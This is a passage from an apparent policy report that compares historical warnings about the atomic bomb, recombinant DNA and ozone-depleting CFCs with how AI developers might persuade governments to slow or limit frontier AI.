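The review also made the claim much more credible. The MAUD Committee initially excluded Frisch and Peierls because of their foreign origins, so other scientists had to examine the idea. They raised the estimate of the uranium needed by a factor of 25 and still thought the bomb would work. By 1941 the British were also devoting scarce scientists to the project in the middle of a war, a sacrifice that signaled to the Americans how seriously they took it. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed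 the bomb, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that Britain's commitment did a lot to turn secretive American committees into a major enterprise.

The next step was also small enough for Roosevelt to approve. He could fund research without committing to build a factory, and he could stop if the results were poor. A developer asking for a wider slowdown might likewise get a 90-day limit more easily than a permanent one, although the limit would have to apply to its rivals too.

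Timing probably explains part of the difference. Between October 1939 and October 1941, Germany conquered most of western Europe and bombed British cities, which gave Roosevelt more reason to worry about a German bomb. Einstein's letter may also have prepared him for the British findings. The historian Wellerstein warns in *A bomb without Einstein?* (2014) that nobody can change one variable in the past and know what would have happened. The memorandum's greater success therefore doesn't prove that its number was responsible.

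### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist and Nobel laureate, escaped from occupied Denmark in autumn 1943 and learned about the bomb project when he reached England. He expected the alliance with the Soviet Union to collapse after the war and an arms race to follow. He wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to approach Stalin about controlling the weapon before it was ready, while the offer could still look friendly.

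In a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he quotes in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), Niels Bohr warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He didn't ask anyone to stop building the bomb, but he argued that preventing a secret race would require countries to be open with each other about their research, industry and military preparations. In return, all of them would get a guarantee of common security.

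Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. Oppenheimer recounts that Churchill and his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, quarrelled while Bohr could hardly speak. Bohr then tried to explain himself in a letter, *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (1944). He compared the physicists with alchemists and praised the friendship between Britain and America, but mentioned control of the weapon only in passing and never proposed talking to Stalin. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

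Roosevelt was much friendlier in August, and Bohr left encouraged. But in September, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park to reject the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb. The *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) also called for enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

They had rejected something Bohr hadn't proposed, since he wanted a private talk with Stalin before any public announcement. Bush misunderstood the proposal even more. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records his belief that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and have Britain and America control it after the war. Roosevelt mostly wanted to know whether Bohr was trustworthy and how Felix Frankfurter, the Supreme Court justice who had arranged the meeting, had heard about the secret project.

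Nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed to anything. Soviet spies had already told him about the bomb, and his scientists were working on one. Approaching him early would therefore have revealed less than Churchill feared, but it might not have achieved much.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

The warning most like the plan in this report proposed a demonstration of the bomb. Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, addressed it to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in June 1945. James Franck, another Nobel laureate, chaired the group, which included Szilard.

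*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of all the United Nations. America could then offer to give up the weapon if other countries accepted controls. An international board might ration uranium ore, or let countries mine freely but keep track of every pound. Without an agreement, the scientists expected an arms race to start no later than the morning after the first demonstration. They thought other countries might need three or four years to catch up with America. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

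They also thought that if international control was unlikely, it might be better not to show the bomb to anyone yet, because other countries would work more slowly "without definite knowledge that the 'thing does work'". But they conceded that leaks might start a race anyway and that secret development would increase distrust. A developer that publicly demonstrates its model faces the same trade-off.

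Compton forwarded the report to Stimson with his own doubts. Four days later, a panel of Compton, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence rejected the proposed demonstration, writing in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945) that they could propose "no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". Franck's group had mainly wanted the demonstration to make a postwar agreement possible, while the panel judged it largely by whether it would make Japan surrender. A developer could face the same problem if it shows officials a model to argue for a slowdown and they ask only whether the model would help them win a conflict.

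On June 21 the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson and President Truman on the bomb, reaffirmed that America should use it at the earliest opportunity. Stimson's assistant summarised the Franck Report's arguments for him on June 26 (Burr 2005, *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*).

The committee granted the scientists one request, in part. The panel had wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and the committee recommended that Truman tell Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July. Truman, without his own interpreter, casually told Stalin that America had a powerful new weapon. He did not mention controlling it, although that had been the purpose of telling Stalin.

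Szilard made a last attempt in July 1945. His first petition, dated July 3, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. He then softened it to attract more support, according to *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945). The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), had 70 signatures. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding.

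Szilard's petition never reached Truman. It went from Compton to an army officer and then to General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and kept it until August. An assistant to Stimson then filed it as secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves had written to Lord Cherwell for information to use against Szilard (Groves, 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*).

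### What explains the pattern

In both warnings that led to action, the messengers offered the state a weapon and named an enemy who might get it first. In the three that failed, they asked leaders to share, delay or give up an advantage. The table compares this possible explanation with two others, wartime and the messengers' standing.

| Warning | Main request | Was the government at war? | Who carried it | Result |
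|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein–Szilard letter | Research and uranium | US: no | Roosevelt's adviser Sachs | A committee and $6,000 |
| Frisch–Peierls memorandum | Start making a bomb | Britain: yes; US in October 1941: no | A British committee, then Bush | A major research programme |
| Bohr's memorandum | Talks with Stalin | Yes | Frankfurter, then Bohr in person | Rejection and enquiries into Bohr |
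| Franck Report | A demonstration and international control | Yes | Compton, with doubts | Rejection |
| Szilard's petition | Conditions on using the bomb | Yes | Compton, then the Army | Truman never saw it |

The United States was still at peace when Roosevelt approved the research in 1939 and 1941, so war alone doesn't explain the American successes. It probably does help explain the failures of 1945, when leaders hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war. It explains Bohr's failure less well, because he asked for nothing that would have delayed the weapon. Negotiations also failed in peacetime, after the United States proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946.

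The messengers' standing explains even less. Szilard was behind both the 1939 letter and the 1945 petition. Bohr was far more famous than Frisch, whom Britain classed as an enemy alien, and he spoke to Roosevelt and Churchill in person. They came to distrust him, but people they trusted also struggled to get a hearing. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) recounts telling Stimson that September that an Anglo-American monopoly might push Russia into developing a bomb secretly and cause a clash in perhaps 20 years. He wanted the government to explore an international agreement. Stimson agreed that it should, but doubted that he could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to discuss it properly.

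The route mattered more, at least for the petition. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum went to people whose job was to assess new ideas, while Szilard's petition had to go through Groves. In April 1945, Groves had argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that America would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. A developer asking for restraint should therefore avoid relying on the agency to deliver its message if that agency is the one that most wants its model.

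Another explanation is that leaders could build a bomb on their own but needed Stalin's consent to control it, so even a president who badly wanted an agreement might have doubted that he could get one. The test ban suggests that leaders will sometimes give up part of an advantage if they can check that their rivals are doing the same. But the need for Stalin's consent doesn't explain why the government rejected everything the scientists asked for in 1945, because Truman could have warned Japan or published detailed surrender terms without it.

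The original pattern fits all five cases, but they are weak evidence for a general rule because they come from one war and involve many of the same people. Both successful warnings offered a weapon and raised the fear of a German one, so they can't show whether either alone would have been enough.

### What changes when the danger already exists

Einstein, Frisch and Peierls described a bomb that nobody had built. A company with a dangerous model can let officials watch it work, so convincing them that it is possible shouldn't take 19 months. But officials can also start using the model at once. In October 1941 Roosevelt was almost four years and about $2 billion away from having a bomb, and for most of that time he could have discussed controls without giving up a weapon he already had. A government that gets access to a working AI model doesn't have that time, as the NSA's reported use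 of Mythos for cyberattacks shows.

The company also has more control than the scientists did. The panel of four wrote that scientists had "no proprietary rights" in atomic energy, and by 1945 the Army had the bombs. Szilard could only ask Truman not to use them. The company can publish its evidence, go to Congress or refuse to hand over its model, although a government can quickly take some of that control away, as the June 2026 order showed.

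A developer can also learn more about its rivals than the atomic scientists could, because it can at least test the models its rivals have released. To learn whether Germany was building a bomb, Frisch and Peierls could suggest little more than watching its uranium purchases and the movements of one German chemist. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said that if he had known this, he "would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. His regret supports the argument that partial knowledge of a new technology can start a race.

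The most hopeful difference from the bomb is that a model nobody can reliably control is already dangerous to the government that wants to use it. If a developer can show this about its model, giving the model up is less of a sacrifice. An atomic bomb doesn't choose its own targets, so Bohr had to persuade leaders that an advantage they were enjoying would become a danger once other countries had it too. Evidence that a model is good at hacking doesn't make it easier to give up, because a government can want that ability for itself, just as Roosevelt wanted the bomb.

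## Warnings by scientists and companies about genes and the ozone layer

The atomic scientists who asked for restraint wanted governments to give up a weapon. The biologists who warned about their own gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s had an easier request, because no government was counting on those experiments to win a war, and enforceable rules followed in less than two years. An AI developer that pauses and asks everyone else to do the same resembles these biologists. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were thinning the ozone layer, resisted limits for most of twelve years and then supported them, much like an AI developer that asks for rules because it expects to do well under them.

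### The gene-splicing moratorium

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973 they could put it into a bacterium, which copied the DNA whenever it divided. They mostly used *E. coli*, a species that also lives in human intestines. Some biologists feared that researchers might accidentally make a strain that resisted antibiotics or carried cancer genes, and that it would escape the lab.

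In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and his student Janet Mertz planned to put them into *E. coli*. A microbiologist telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* work, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director of the US National Institutes of Health. Berg lost his lead because he paused alone. In 1973 another of his students worked with two outside scientists, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, to copy frog genes in bacteria, and Berg's group lost the credit for being first.

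Boyer described the splicing technique at a conference that June, and the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Their letter, dated July 17, 1973, appeared in *Science* in September. The academy put Berg in charge. On July 26, 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. According to Time's *Doomsday*, scientists hadn't tried to police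 themselves like this since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that Germany might use.

The eleven signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had more to lose than most. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium. They helped organise it, so they aren't neutral, but no other history of the period contradicts their account of the months before the meeting.

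About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from February 24 to 27, 1975. They argued a lot. James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without the detailed restrictions one working group had proposed. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits that a laboratory accident could bring, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up writing the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The next morning they decided that most work could resume with precautions matched to the risk, but that some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the final statement.

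The new NIH committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. On June 23, 1976, the National Institutes of Health (1976) issued detailed guidelines, which were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and applied from that day to its own laboratories and everyone it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

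### Why the biologists complied

Few laboratories could do this work, and the NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its support, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Fredrickson also planned to ask journals to have authors describe their safety precautions. Biologists who secretly broke the safety rules gained little, because they got credit for a discovery only by publishing it, whereas an AI company can benefit from a secret model by using it to build the next one.

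The moratorium also put little money at risk at first. The organisers wrote in the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) that nobody had yet found a practical use. But some people expected one soon. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and most of the scientists at Asilomar didn't know about the patent application. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976.

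Compliance with the NIH rules got worse once researchers were racing to make insulin. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Yi (2025) describes how a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat insulin genes in early 1977 using a carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified. His colleagues discovered the mistake on February 4 but kept working with the results for a while before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules". Genentech legally avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene, because the rules mainly covered natural DNA that might contain something unknown.

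The guidelines also bound only people with federal money, and accounts differ on how much this mattered. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* credits federal agencies with compelling the few private laboratories to obey. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes most companies as complying voluntarily. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) agrees that the federal guidelines didn't constrain private companies, but finds that local rules did. Johnson and Scheffler's view of the federal guidelines is more convincing, since Congress was still considering a bill in 1980 just to make privately funded researchers notify the government of their work.

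### Scientists as their own regulators

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought the NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest because it would regulate the research it paid for. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the Asilomar participants that the public had to take part in the decisions. The meeting's agenda gave these critics a good argument. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside the genetic engineering of humans and the military uses of the technique. The organisers also considered inviting, but did not invite, Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit from it.

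Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda on purpose, because time was short and those uses were still speculative. That is a fair defence of limiting a four-day meeting to laboratory safety, but a weaker one of leaving out people who lived next door to the laboratories. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg as later writing that researchers had feared public debate would put "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". So the biologists had a selfish reason to regulate themselves, much as critics say AI companies have one to ask for regulation.

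The public got involved anyway. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, stopped all recombinant DNA work there for three months. It appointed a review board that included clerical workers and neighbourhood leaders as well as physicians, and the board recommended going beyond the NIH guidelines. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, some of which proposed a complete halt or licences for laboratories, but none passed. Berg told a television interviewer in 1977 that speaking out had been right at the time, but that he wasn't sure he would do it again, according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science.

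The NIH loosened the limits as evidence came in. Scientists concluded in 1977 that K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. The NIH first eased the rules substantially at the end of 1978, then again in January and November 1980. In July 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12, which was used in about 80 percent of all studies. Baltimore and a colleague wanted to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that millions of experiments had been done without any documented harm to public health.

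The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered two kinds of experiment, so the mistake did little harm, though a sceptical official could still call it a false alarm and discount the next warning. Safer experiments continued in the meantime, which let researchers learn that the danger was small. An AI developer asking for a limit could likewise propose a narrow rule, continued safety research and a set procedure for relaxing the rule if the danger turns out to be minor.

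### From spray cans to the ozone hole

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam. They aren't toxic, and they stay in the air for a very long time because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs eventually drift up to the stratosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from a molecule of ozone, soon loses it and is free to attack another molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy a great deal of ozone this way, and ozone protects living things from ultraviolet radiation.

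DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) tells the company's side in detail, with help from DuPont officials. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and it joined other firms in spending $3 million to $5 million on studies. It also asked Congress to wait two or three years and warned that CFC-related industries employed more than 200,000 Americans. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company's chairman calling the ozone-depletion theory "a load of rubbish" in 1975.

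Companies that used CFCs acted before the federal government did. In 1975 the consumer-products company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other large companies followed. The United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978, but most European governments did not. American CFC producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and had more factories than they needed. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade.

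The danger then seemed to shrink. In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. A 1980 proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate other uses of CFCs was not adopted, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted a loss that large or that fast. In September 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits on CFC production. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve production by 2000. The protocol entered into force on January 1, 1989.

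### What moved DuPont

DuPont said it had followed the science. In June 1986 two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that continued growth in CFC production would seriously damage the ozone layer under almost all the assumptions they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice to cap production. But Steed and McFarland had used models much like those in a 1985 World Meteorological Organization report, and scientists were still arguing about whether CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole. Science was probably part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why DuPont wanted a treaty.

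Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. CFCs earned DuPont little by the 1980s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the engineering skill to make them. Nobody would pay those prices while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for substitutes. It later planned to meet up to 40 percent of the demand for CFCs with one family of substitutes. At five to ten times the old price, those sales alone would bring in two to four times the revenue of the whole CFC market (0.4 × 5 = 2 and 0.4 × 10 = 4), though the new factories would be expensive.

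European producers suspected that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough. Maxwell and Briscoe found that it had made only limited progress, which isn't surprising after years without funding. DuPont was betting that it would be better than its competitors at developing substitutes, and it didn't yet have a finished product to protect.

*Clean Air Warrior*, by the environmental group NRDC, gives a different account, in which the group's own lawsuit played a large role. NRDC had sued the EPA for failing to act on CFCs, and the settlement required a decision on domestic production by 1986. Without a treaty, American companies could have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. NRDC has an interest in emphasizing its lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe also report that Steed thought strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont preferred a weaker treaty to a faster phase-out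 at home, and a mostly American ban had already hurt its aerosol business.

Fear of American-only rules explains the timing better than hope of profit does. Substitutes would have been just as expensive in 1980, yet that year DuPont helped to organise a lobby against the EPA's proposal. By 1986, however, the ozone hole had alarmed the public and the EPA had a deadline. European companies had the same long-term interest in substitutes but no such deadline, and they accepted a cap only reluctantly. They also still had an aerosol market to lose, so the comparison isn't perfect. The prospect of selling substitutes probably mattered most by reducing what DuPont stood to lose by giving in.

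### A supporter nobody had to trust

Governments didn't have to decide which motive was real, because other people had measured the harm. In 1987 research flights over Antarctica found chlorine monoxide, the compound that forms when chlorine takes oxygen from ozone. In March 1988 a scientific panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, reported that the Northern Hemisphere had already lost 1.7 to 3 percent of its ozone, and up to 6 percent in winter. Less than a week later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its vice-presidents had argued for going first so that DuPont would get most of the credit.

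DuPont could admit to governments, as outside scientists could not, that the industry could develop substitutes within about five years. The company also won over its customers and tried to persuade other producers. An AI developer's knowledge of what a safeguard costs, or how quickly a rival could copy a model, might be just as useful to officials who doubt everything it says about danger.

Governments also did not let DuPont set the terms for replacing CFCs. The company wanted 20 to 30 years to switch, but in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. Congress taxed the extra profits that CFC makers earned from the shortage. DuPont lobbied hard against limits on some of its substitutes, which still did some damage to ozone, but Congress imposed them anyway. Electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards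 with water-based solutions, or to processes that needed no cleaning, without waiting for DuPont's products.

### Which conditions AI developers meet

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Time from warning to binding limit | 19 months from the 1973 letter to interim rules for federally funded work; 35 months to the full guidelines | About 4 years from the 1974 paper to the US aerosol ban; about 14½ years to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force |
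| Who verified the danger | Nobody; later research suggested it was small | British scientists, research flights and a scientific panel |
| What compliance cost | Delayed experiments and expensive laboratories, with few products at stake | New factories and equipment, with the cost spread over many users and higher prices for producers |
| Whether a substitute existed | Partly: weakened bacteria and safer experiments | Candidates existed, but none was ready to replace CFCs in most uses in 1986 |

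Frontier AI developers are few, as the laboratories were, so a small group could in principle agree to stop. Like DuPont, American developers also have a reason to want an international rule, since an American limit would bind them but not Chinese companies. This suggests that officials could win reluctant developers over to an international rule by preparing a domestic limit with a firm date. That kind of threat seems to have worked better on DuPont than twelve years of scientific argument.

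The other conditions are mostly missing. No single funder can punish an AI company that breaks the rules. The nearest equivalent is the few companies that make advanced chips, and governments would have to deliberately use them as leverage. The biologists began to break and avoid their rules when a first product was still only a prospect, whereas AI developers already have enormous revenue at stake. DuPont could replace what it gave up with something more expensive, but slower AI development doesn't give anyone a new product to sell. The leading AI company can sell its current models for longer, but that is worth less to a company that is behind. A rule requiring better safeguards might reward whichever company has the best ones, but it wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down.

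Independent evaluators can test an AI model's hacking ability, but they need the developer's permission to access an unreleased model, whereas any country with the right instruments could measure ozone. Nobody can yet track the risk of losing control of AI from year to year the way scientists tracked the ozone layer.

Time is the hardest condition to meet. Even after DuPont changed sides, the ozone treaty took a year to sign and more than two years to enter into force. The biologists were faster because they stopped their experiments first and got binding rules afterwards. Interim rules came seven months after their call for a moratorium. That is slightly longer than a six-month lead in AI would last, but the biologists' competitors had stopped too, so nobody fell behind. AI developers would need a similar agreement with their rivals to gain that time, and the September 2026 antitrust lawsuit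 has made such an agreement legally risky.
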